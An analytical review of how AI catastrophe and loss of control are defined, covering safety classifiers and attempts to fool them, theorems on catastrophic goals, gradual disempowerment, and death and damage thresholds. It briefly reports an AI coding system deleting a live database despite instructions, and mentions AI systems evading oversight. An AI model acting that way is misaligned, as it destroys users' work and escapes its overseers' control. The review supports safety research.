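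Two labellers still gave different answers for 391 of 100,033 ordinary passages (0.39%), and they disagreed on 10.2% of passages that people had written to fool the classifier. In one of those, a character who has just arrived in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died too. Deciding whether that sentence "introduces an injury" involves interpreting fiction as much as judging safety.

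The final labels for the ordinary text included 2,447 injuries. Each of the four versions of the classifier missed two or three of them and rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. Labellers had disagreed 391 times, so if the people who settled those disagreements had drawn the boundary slightly differently, the number of misses could easily have doubled.

This low miss rate came mostly from a very cautious threshold. The final version rejected any sentence that scored above 0.18%. If the scores were true probabilities, that threshold would be right for someone who thought a missed injury was about 550 times as bad as a false alarm. The caution had little downside here because the language model could propose another sentence. Raters who compared filtered and unfiltered stories liked them almost equally.

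Ziegler and colleagues also paid contractors to find injuries that the classifier would miss, and retrained it on what they found. This roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find another missed injury, from 13 to 26 minutes with a specially built tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It didn't measurably reduce misses on ordinary text. Ziegler wrote in a retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), that the team had originally aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injurious sentence.

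In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results a little disappointing and partly blamed the definition, which was so wide that much of the classifier's capacity went to ambiguous cases. He would now define the real catastrophe narrowly and use a wider definition for training, to leave a safety margin. The classifier would then flag borderline passages, but missing one would not count as a catastrophe. Using two definitions also seems a good idea for laws and company policies, which often use the same one to trigger a warning and to describe the harm it is meant to prevent.

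Companies now use similar filters on text that could do real damage. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In automated tests, attempts to get forbidden answers succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. In 2026, Anthropic reported that a successor system had a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic.

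These filters reject far less harmless text than Redwood's did, probably in part because requests about chemical weapons are rarer in ordinary conversation than injuries are in adventure stories. But the figures measure success by Anthropic's rules, which focus on weapons that could cause mass casualties. An answer that breaks those rules counts as a miss if the filters let it through, whether or not anyone could have used it to hurt people. The filters could also show no errors even if an AI system helped a dictator take power without such weapons.

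### Catastrophic goals

A predicate can also apply to a system's goals before the system has done anything. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe the world as a set of possible states. A function *f* gives the value of each state to people, and a function *g* gives its value to an AI agent. An *optimiser* is any process that, as its power *k* grows, shifts probability towards the states that *g* values most. The goal *g* is *η-catastrophic* for *f* if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all states some chance:

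lim sup E[*f*] ≤ η as *k* → ∞

In words, once the agent is powerful enough, the expected value to people stays at or below η, or gets arbitrarily close to it. The bound η can be as low as the lowest value of *f* but must be less than the highest. If η is the lowest value, Cross and colleagues simply call *g* catastrophic.

Their example is an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

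| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings, but it ranks the crash highest. Suppose all four settings start equally likely, so the expected value to people is 0.5. One standard optimiser multiplies each setting's probability by e^(*kg*) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The expected value falls to 0.26 at *k* = 10 and to 0.006 at *k* = 50.

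The words "every optimiser" make the definition strict. If the agent valued the crash and the best setting equally, one optimiser might choose the crash and another the best setting. The goal would then not be catastrophic by this definition, although most people would refuse to let such an agent run a railway. The definition can also include trivial cases. If the worst possible state were worth 0.8 to people and the best 0.9, a goal that led to the worst state would still be catastrophic. To exclude such cases, one has to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic and set η accordingly.

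Cross and colleagues use the definition to ask whether a test during training could keep out every catastrophic goal. Suppose the world has finitely many states, and passing the test guarantees that *f* and *g* disagree on at most a share β of them. If people consider no state perfect (a value of 1) and don't value all states equally, then by Theorem 4.1 a catastrophic goal can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. One disagreement is enough, as in the railway example. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, and the test would have to rule out disagreement on even one of them.

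The test can allow more disagreement when there are perfect states, because a catastrophic goal must misjudge all of them as well as overrate a bad one. If *f* takes at least three values, the limit under Theorem 4.2 is the number of perfect states plus one, divided by the total number of states. With nine perfect states out of 100, a catastrophic goal can pass only if the test allows disagreement on at least 10% of states.

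The result is worse for a continuous world, in which *f* and *g* are continuous functions that both range from 0 to 1. By Theorem 5.1, if the test allows any error, however small and rare, some catastrophic goal will pass it. The proof adds a narrow spike to *f* at the state people like least, which makes that state the agent's favourite. The spike can be so narrow that randomly chosen test points almost always miss it.

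An agent can also care about everything that people care about and still have a catastrophic goal. A restaurant's agent might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but give so much weight to meals that it sacrifices satisfaction completely. Theorem 6.1 covers goals that increase with all the right attributes but trade them off differently than people do, provided that the attributes have limited ranges. A state is efficient if no attribute can improve without another getting worse. An η-catastrophic goal of this kind exists exactly when people value some efficient state at η or less.

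All four theorems show that catastrophic goals exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked function isn't particularly natural and that a strong test should usually select well-behaved goals. To calculate the probability of a catastrophic goal, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each function. They considered assuming that simpler functions are more likely, but the probability can then be almost anything, depending on how one measures simplicity.

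The predicate also needs a single function *f* for human values. As with the rewards that Plaut and colleagues compare, the verdict on situation D depends on whether *f* includes people's control over their own future. In situation C, the AI systems that support the dictatorship may pursue only the dictator's goals, so the predicate would have to apply to the dictator's goals as well.

### Whether a general detector could exist

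Each detector so far covers a limited domain, such as one game or one kind of text. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that no program can detect harm in general. Suppose a program called Harm could always correctly determine whether running a given program on a given input would hurt people. For any harmless calculation, we could write a new program that performs the calculation and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful. The new program hurts people exactly when the calculation finishes, so Harm could be used to determine whether any calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for all calculations, so Harm can't exist.

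The proof is sound, but it rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. A conservative detector can approve the programs it can verify as safe and block the rest, including some harmless ones. For example, it could approve only programs that are certain to stop within a million steps and use only actions from an approved list. Software engineers already rely on incomplete tests like this, such as compilers that reject some programs that would have run without trouble.

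Christiano's oracle also has an easier task than Harm, because it judges a finite transcript and doesn't have to predict whether a program will stop. It may still have to predict how the recorded actions will affect the world, which can be very hard, but Turing's theorem doesn't make that impossible.

The Alignment Research Center likewise accepts that accurately estimating how often a network will trigger C is at least as hard as the "NP-hard" problems, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. It hopes that rougher estimates will be enough, and gives the example of a logical formula made of many clauses. If each clause involves three different variables, random values satisfy it with probability 7/8. Multiplying these probabilities for 100 clauses gives a chance of about 1.6 in a million that random values satisfy the whole formula. That is a sensible estimate for a formula picked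 at random, but it could be far too low for one designed to be easy to satisfy. A trained network is not random either, so an estimate for it would have to account for how training shaped it.

A detector that blocks everything is safe but useless, so a conservative detector should also be judged by how much useful work it allows. Redwood's system could reject a quarter of harmless sentences and remain useful because there are many good ways to continue a story. Ziegler expected the same caution to reduce usefulness much more in tasks with few good options. The Alignment Research Center notes that filtering a system's actions could itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe alternative.

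## Catastrophe without deaths through lost human control

In situation D, people spend thirty years handing decisions to AI systems, prosper, and can no longer take the decisions back. A detector that checks one action at a time can miss this. Definitions that count deaths miss it because nobody has to die. Under the 10% death threshold used in the 2022 forecasting tournament, D would not have counted as a catastrophe. A rule that adds up the harm from a single incident also fails, because D has no incident. Chin describes gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many AI systems and no single defining event.

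### Slow causes and a sudden end

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that most writing on existential risk from AI assumes an abrupt event. She quotes Ord, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that are bad in sum. Under what she calls the *decisive* hypothesis, the risk is that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) abruptly causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under her alternative, the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

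Ord's own view is less abrupt than this suggests, since his decisive event can be the point of no return in a slow decline.

Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses differ mainly in their causes, which she traces with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a network affect one another. A disturbance spreads through the network, grows as one failure sets off others, and may push the whole system past a threshold into a different state. In the decisive case, the disturbance comes from a single superintelligence, such as an AI with the goal of making paperclips. It acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more, and no part of the economy or government is strong enough to stop it. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems do local damage in different parts of society, and each kind of damage makes the others harder to repair.

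Her main example, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that nobody trusts can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

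Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or making recovery impossible. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would be permanent, and societies recovered from COVID-19. To the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions, she answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring. But she doesn't say how much accumulated harm is critical, so there is not yet a threshold for raising the alarm.

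The accumulative hypothesis covers catastrophes that build slowly, but only if they end in a triggered collapse. The MISTER scenario includes blackouts and wars, so it would probably show up in a death count eventually. Situation D has neither a trigger nor a collapse, so it does not strictly meet Kasirzadeh's definition of an accumulative catastrophe either.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe something much closer to D in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by asking why economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want. Their argument doesn't require an AI system that seeks power or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

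One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator can't ignore everyone. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

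AI could remove the need for people. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. As AI takes over work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, who then have less influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, much like existing states funded by oil revenue. Automated police and armies would also remove a long-standing check on rulers, since human soldiers can refuse orders.

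Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. Nobody is poor, but citizens now rely on the state for income, while the state no longer needs them. A state that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens also gains more power over what they see and hear.

Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can't "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In *relative* disempowerment, people stay rich, or get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible" and could plausibly end in extinction.

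Situation D is relative disempowerment that has become permanent. Kulveit and colleagues give two different accounts of why that would be bad. When they discuss the economy, they call it an enormous loss of human potential even if the quality of life never falls below today's, which would make D a catastrophe however well people live. When they discuss culture, they concede that the result is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but worry that people would be unable to correct a harmful trend later. On that account, D is a catastrophe only if such a trend is likely.

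Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would unfold as either Kasirzadeh or Kulveit and colleagues describe. He argues that both extrapolate from technological trends and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, he says, societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Expectations alone can change events, as when a bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause a political upheaval before such AI exists.

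Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence the governments and cultures that might restrain them, and they think AI could help states predict and suppress protest. But they don't show that these forces would outweigh the opposition, so Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the probability of a permanent loss of influence. It has less bearing on the definition, because such a loss could be a catastrophe even if it was unlikely. The conflict that Jedlička expects could also do great harm.

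### Delegation as a choice

People already leave many decisions to doctors, pilots and central banks. If AI systems decide better and everyone prospers, handing over more decisions to them may be a sensible choice rather than a harm.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection some support. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can have this kind of control without controlling the AI systems themselves. Control also comes in levels, so a passenger who lets software choose every turn may still choose the destination. The paper also reports the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that self-control is usually good, but control over others can amount to slavery.

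By this definition, how D is classified depends on which decisions people gave up. If the AI systems still pursue whatever goals people set, people have lost control only over the means. But Chin and colleagues also count the inability to change goals as a loss of control. So a society that still gets what it wanted thirty years ago but can't change its goals has lost control, even if it is comfortable.

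They also summarise a 2024 paper by Bales that separates three kinds of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, AI systems undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future. As described, D requires only disenfranchisement, which may be why people disagree about it more than they would about a violent takeover.

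It is also unclear who made the choice in D. Competing companies might all delegate for fear of falling behind, even though all of them would prefer that none did. Children born during the thirty years inherit the arrangement without agreeing to it. That alone doesn't make it wrong, since parents who emigrate also choose for their descendants. But the objection seems strongest where people could still change their minds, which they can't do in D.

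### Grades of lost control

Critch and Krueger (2020) made an early attempt to define this kind of danger in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They call an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if all of humanity agreed to. Situation D could meet this test without any deaths. Situation C, the dictatorship with AI backing, probably doesn't, because that agreement would include the dictator, who could order the AI systems to stop. Prepotence is not itself a harm, since an unstoppable change could be very good, so the concept has the same limitation as the strict definition of a trap.

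Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control", but their definitions differ. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two prominent ones. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science, required AI systems to be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

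These two definitions can classify the same incident differently. An AI coding system recently wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The case arguably meets the EU definition because users could not reliably direct the system, but it doesn't meet the safety report's because they easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues respond by dividing loss of control into grades. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate economic damage. They graded these by severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

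| Grade | Harm | Can people contain it? | Approximate boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Yes, fairly easily | Less than $1.4 billion in damage |
| Bounded | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | Between $1.4 billion and existential catastrophe |
| Strict | The most severe possible, such as extinction | No | Existential catastrophe |

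Stix and colleagues took the lower boundary from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted it for inflation. For the upper boundary they used existential catastrophe, an existing concept that combines the greatest possible scale with permanence. They say it marks the point at which humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense". They found no numerical definition of it, so the line's position on their graph is only illustrative.

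A Bounded event therefore becomes Strict when it is both as severe as possible and impossible to contain. Situation B, the pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, would be Bounded if AI systems outside human control had caused it, because the pandemic ends. Persistence concerns only whether people can stop further harm. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes from falling, rather than standing the fallen ones back up. Nobody can undo the 800 million deaths in B, but they add to its severity and don't make it persistent.

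The graph plots severity against persistence. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so every scenario lies on the diagonal. They think the two are close enough for these 12 cases, but the method can't distinguish a brief disaster from a mild harm that never ends, as D requires. An economy that grew rapidly under AI management might show no damage by this measure. The playbook excludes human disempowerment because of "its uncertain nature".

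If existential catastrophe is the boundary, the disputes about that term also apply here. Ord's definition would include a permanent dystopia, while the playbook's summary describes Strict loss of control as human extinction.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* changed the definition of loss of control, which now requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". This settles a question that Stix and colleagues had raised about the 2025 edition, namely whether a case still counts as loss of control if recovery is possible but very expensive. Suppose people could stop a group of AI systems by shutting down most of the world's data centres for a month. There is a clear path to regaining control, but it is extremely costly, so the case fits the 2026 wording better than the old one. Now suppose engineers see no way to stop a system on Monday but find a cheap one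 on Friday. The case seemed to meet the 2025 definition on Monday, but it never met the 2026 one, because a cheap way to regain control existed all along.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency plan on whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". It notes that even when regaining control is impossible, the outcome need not be extinction, though the resulting state of the world would be locked in indefinitely.

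Neither C nor D clearly fits the 2026 definition. In C, the AI systems may be under the dictator's control, in which case they don't operate "outside of anyone's control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains that the 2025 edition separated *active* loss of control, in which AI systems evade or oppose oversight, from *passive* loss, in which people delegate too much. A footnote in the 2026 edition limits its section on loss of control to the active kind, which may exclude D, and refers readers elsewhere for a partial discussion of over-reliance.

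### Permanent endpoints with and without a disaster

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 preprint by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, gives slow disempowerment its own place in the definition. It distinguishes three permanent endpoints:

- **Human extinction**, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse**, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation.
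- **Permanent human disempowerment**, in which humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over civilisation's course, along with any realistic means of restoring it.

People could be numerous and rich at the third endpoint. Delegation alone isn't enough to reach it. People can avoid it without supervising every action, as long as they can still challenge important decisions and change the arrangements. According to the preprint, deciding which kinds of influence matter, and whose, is a value judgment. In situation C, one human dictator has enormous influence and almost everyone else has none, so calling C disempowerment means deciding that the dictator's influence doesn't count as humanity's.

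The endpoints can overlap, so adding up their separate probabilities could count some futures twice. The preprint instead takes the chance of reaching at least one of them, and applies its split between futures with and without a catastrophe to that. Gradual disempowerment belongs to the branch without a catastrophe. In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, one catastrophe in ten ends permanently, and there is a 1% chance of reaching a permanent endpoint without a catastrophe:

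0.05 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.015

The total risk of 1.5% combines 1% from futures without a catastrophe and 0.5% from futures with one. An analyst who looked only for catastrophes would miss two thirds of the total risk. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would lower the total only to 1.25%, if the 1% from other futures stayed the same.

The preprint gives no calibrated numbers, so the two thirds is not an estimate. The calculation only shows that leaving out the branch without a catastrophe means assuming its probability is zero. The calculation also can't show that a catastrophe caused the endpoint that followed it. If a society was already losing control when an unrelated disaster struck, the split would still put that future in the catastrophe branch.

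### The missing moment

Many definitions require a date on which the catastrophe happened, but a gradual process may not have an obvious one. Suppose that taking back the delegated decisions would cost 2% of a year's economic output at the start of situation D, and that the cost doubles every five years. People lose control in the twelfth year if "extremely costly" means 10% of output, in the twenty-fourth if it means 50%, and in the twenty-ninth if the cost must exceed a full year's output, though nothing unusual happens in any of those years.

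*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and describes a 0-to-5 scale of warning levels from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. With a scale, there is no need to pick a single day on which control was lost. Someone still has to decide which response each level calls for, and events at the early levels can be very common, since even a chatbot that gets around one of its restrictions has technically escaped control.

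Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points among the questions researchers have yet to answer. They propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, or the complexity of new laws. These measures could show that human influence is falling, but they would be less useful for judging whether people could regain it, because a company that delegates 90% of its decisions may be able to reverse that in a week, while one that delegates 30% may be unable to reverse it.

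### Permanence that nobody can observe

Even if everyone agrees that people have lost control, no one can observe that the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. If a society has tried to regain control for a hundred years without success, and its chance of succeeding is the same every year, then by the rule used earlier for tests without failures, the evidence is compatible with a chance of up to about 3% a year. At that rate, it would have a 95% chance of regaining control in the next hundred years.

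A claim of permanence therefore needs evidence about what prevents recovery, such as a security system that can defeat every possible revolt. People may lack that evidence, as in Greaves's case of the secret lock-in. They may also be too pessimistic and give up while recovery is still possible.

Greaves uses expected value and so doesn't need to wait for proof. The preprint separates the outcome from the estimate, so a low chance of recovery means a high risk of a permanent endpoint but doesn't establish that the world has reached one. Greaves can classify situation C, which has a 1% chance of ending, on the day of the takeover. Under the preprint's definitions, the classification depends on whether the 1% chance is a realistic means of restoring human influence and, if it is, on what happens later.

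In D, people may never discover that they can't take a decision back, because those who are prospering have little reason to try. Regular exercises in which a hospital or a tax office worked without its AI systems would reveal the problem earlier, but only for the services that took part.

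## Counting deaths and damage on a global scale

Many definitions of global catastrophe use a numerical threshold because officials can count the dead and estimate the cost of the damage, whereas nobody can observe that a loss of control is permanent. The proposed thresholds range from 10 million to about 2 billion deaths, and some writers count everyone a disaster affects instead of only the dead.

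### How a loose range became a cut-off

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, define a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They count a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region escapes it, but not one that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake. They leave the range between these figures vague and see no need yet for an exact cut-off.

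The upper point is a thousand times the lower one, so many real disasters fall in the vague range between them. COVID-19 may be one of them. Governments reported about 7 million deaths, which is inside the range, but estimates from excess mortality (deaths above the number expected in normal years) are at least twice as high, which would put the pandemic above the range.

Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of past global catastrophes includes the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, both world wars, the Taiping Rebellion and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. The last two happened in one country, so an event seems to qualify without wide geographic spread if it kills enough people. Bostrom and Cirkovic add that the list depends on how one divides misfortunes into events. A disease that kills 600,000 people a year, roughly malaria's toll, kills 10 million in seventeen years, which could count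 as one global catastrophe or as seventeen smaller events.

Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, summarised Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, or more. This summary changes which events qualify. A disaster that killed 5 million people would fall short of Baum's death threshold, but the book leaves open whether it would count. Bostrom and Cirkovic also name worldwide tyranny as a possible global catastrophe. A tyranny that killed few people and kept the economy running could severely harm human well-being without reaching either of Baum's thresholds.

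### Shares of humanity, and a law without numbers

Other definitions use a share of the world's population. *The AI Risk Spectrum* sets the threshold at about 10% of people affected and gives the 1918 influenza as an example, with 50 to 100 million deaths. Those deaths were roughly 3% to 6% of the people then alive, so the influenza qualifies only if survivors who fell ill also count. Some astronomers who study asteroid impacts have used a higher threshold, the death of a quarter of humanity.

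A threshold set at a fixed number of deaths becomes easier to reach as the population grows. Ten million deaths were a little over 0.5% of humanity in 1918 and are about 0.12% today. A fixed number makes sense to someone who thinks each death matters equally, however many other people are alive. Someone mainly concerned with whether civilisation could keep working will prefer a share of the population, because a world of eight billion people can lose 10 million and still function.

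The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whose definitions are now in the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code, defines its terms without numerical thresholds. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An existential risk is the potential for human extinction. A permanent dictatorship could therefore be a global catastrophic risk under the Act but not an existential one. The Act also defines a "catastrophic incident", which can be local. An event would qualify if it caused extraordinary casualties, or disruption that severely affected the economy or "national morale" in one area.

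The bill that the U.S. Congress first considered also covered events that could "destroy" civilisation. The final text omits that word, which probably changes little, since any event that destroys civilisation also harms it.

The Act can work without a threshold because it mainly orders the government to study these risks and report on them every ten years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out the first assessment for RAND, a research organisation, and kept the Act's wording. They used qualitative judgement to place the threats on a comparative chart, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* reproduces. A threat's inclusion on the chart does not require any company to stop selling a product, but a law that imposed duties on companies would need a clearer test.

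With a round figure of 8 billion for today's population, the definitions compare as follows.

| Definition | Rule | Deaths needed today |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 book, too small | 10,000 deaths or $10 billion | 10,000 is not enough |
| 2008 book, large enough | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | 10 million |
| Share affected | About 10% of people | No minimum, but 800 million affected |
| 2022 tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% die within five years | More than 800 million |
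| Asteroid research | A quarter of humanity dies | 2 billion |
| 2022 tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Nearly 8 billion |
| US Act of 2022 | Significant harm or setback to civilisation | No number |

### Questions that a judge can settle

The Act's phrase "set back human civilization" would be too vague for judging forecasts, so the 2022 forecasting tournament, which ran from June to October according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, used the two numerical cut-offs in the table. The threshold for a catastrophe is very high. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, and a catastrophe would have to cause an average of 160 million additional deaths a year for five years.

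These were the median forecasts for AI. The figures for extinction come from Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

| | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median probability of extinction is nearly eight times as high. The ratio of extinction to catastrophe is similar for the two groups, at 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These ratios are rough because the medians come from separate questions, but they suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

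Participants made these forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that then happened, against 24.6% from experts. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates of the danger because of their record on short-range questions, though misjudging the speed of progress doesn't prove that either group misjudged the danger.

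The cut-offs leave out some of the worst outcomes. Suppose an AI-designed virus makes everyone infertile in 2040 but kills nobody. In 2100 the youngest people are about 60 and billions are still alive, so a judge would answer "no" to both questions, although humanity is about to die out. The 5,000-person threshold can also misclassify outcomes. Four thousand survivors on a well-stocked island would count as extinction even if their descendants repopulated the Earth, while 6,000 scattered survivors who could never meet would not.

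Like situation D, any loss of human control that most people survived would meet neither cut-off. Forecasters who thought extinction unlikely argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach millions of people in remote places. These are good reasons to expect survivors, but not to expect that the survivors would be in charge.

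The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now runs a regular survey called LEAP, whose panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. LEAP has asked about different and much smaller harms than the tournament did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the survey of April and May 2026 covered AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty years, and its effects on people's ability to solve problems, make difficult decisions, form relationships and think creatively. Situation D, in which people gradually hand their decisions to AI, might show up in such answers long before it showed up in a death count. But the survey asked about people's ability to make decisions, which they could keep even if they lost the power to make the important ones.

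The next survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people. Experts and superforecasters both thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. Participants also answered some questions for particular scenarios of AI progress, which helps separate the risk that fast progress adds from the risk that exists anyway. The survey's threshold is too far from the 2022 one for a comparison of the figures to show that people had come to see catastrophe as more likely.

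### Six levels of harm

A severity scale can keep more information than a single threshold, which only sorts events into two groups. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale with six levels. The paper adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. An assessor traces a path from some feature of an AI system to a harm, then assigns the harm a severity level and a likelihood band.

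The boundaries between the levels come from Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The formula starts with the eighth, which is 21, and multiplies in one more for each level:

HSL(*n*) = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(*n* + 7)

HSL stands for "harm severity level", and Wisakanto and colleagues round the results. The first five are:

- 21
- 21 × 34 = 714
- 714 × 55 = 39,270
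- 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030
- 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

The formula gives the upper end of each level, which is also where the next one begins. HSL(1) is 21, so level 1 runs from one death to 21, and an event with 30 deaths belongs to level 2. For level 6 the formula would give about 117 billion deaths, more than fourteen times the world's population, so in practice the top level has no upper end.

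Wisakanto and colleagues then match the deaths to other kinds of harm. The fourth column below shows what the damage would be if level 1's rate of $10 million per death applied at every level.

| Level | Deaths from | Damage from, as published | Damage from, at $10 million per death | Social disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | Large protests that disrupt the economy |
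| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | $200 million | Serious riots in several cities |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | $7 billion | Widespread rioting or martial law |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $400 billion | Severe destabilisation of several states |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $35 trillion | Order breaks down in dozens of countries |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $5,000 trillion | Widespread collapse of civilisation |

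Two of the dollar figures don't fit the pattern of the others. The $40 billion at level 4 looks like a mistake for $400 billion. Hurricane Katrina, one of the examples for level 3, did about $125 billion of damage, which fits level 3 only if level 4 begins at $400 billion. The $400 trillion at level 6 may be deliberate, since the pattern would give $5,000 trillion, roughly ten times most estimates of all the wealth in the world. But the lower figure reduces the rate to $800,000 per death.

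The column for lost jobs contains a clearer error. Levels 1 to 4 equate one death with roughly 300 people out of work for a year, which would put level 5 at about a billion people. The published figure is 15,000, which, taken literally, would put the closure of a few large factories at the same level as the Second World War.

These slips can change a risk rating. An AI failure that did $100 billion of damage would be level 4 in the published column and level 3 in the corrected one. If its probability were at least one in ten, the risk would score 8 out of 9 on the paper's matrix at level 4 and 7 at level 3.

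Even if the figures were corrected, the exchange rates between kinds of harm would still be value judgments. Bostrom and Cirkovic's reference points imply $1 million per death, a tenth of the rate here. Wisakanto and colleagues also give Brexit and the Iraq War as examples of the same level, although Brexit changed trade and political relations and the war killed very large numbers of people. An assessor may have good reasons to treat them as equally severe, but counts of deaths and damage can't provide those reasons.

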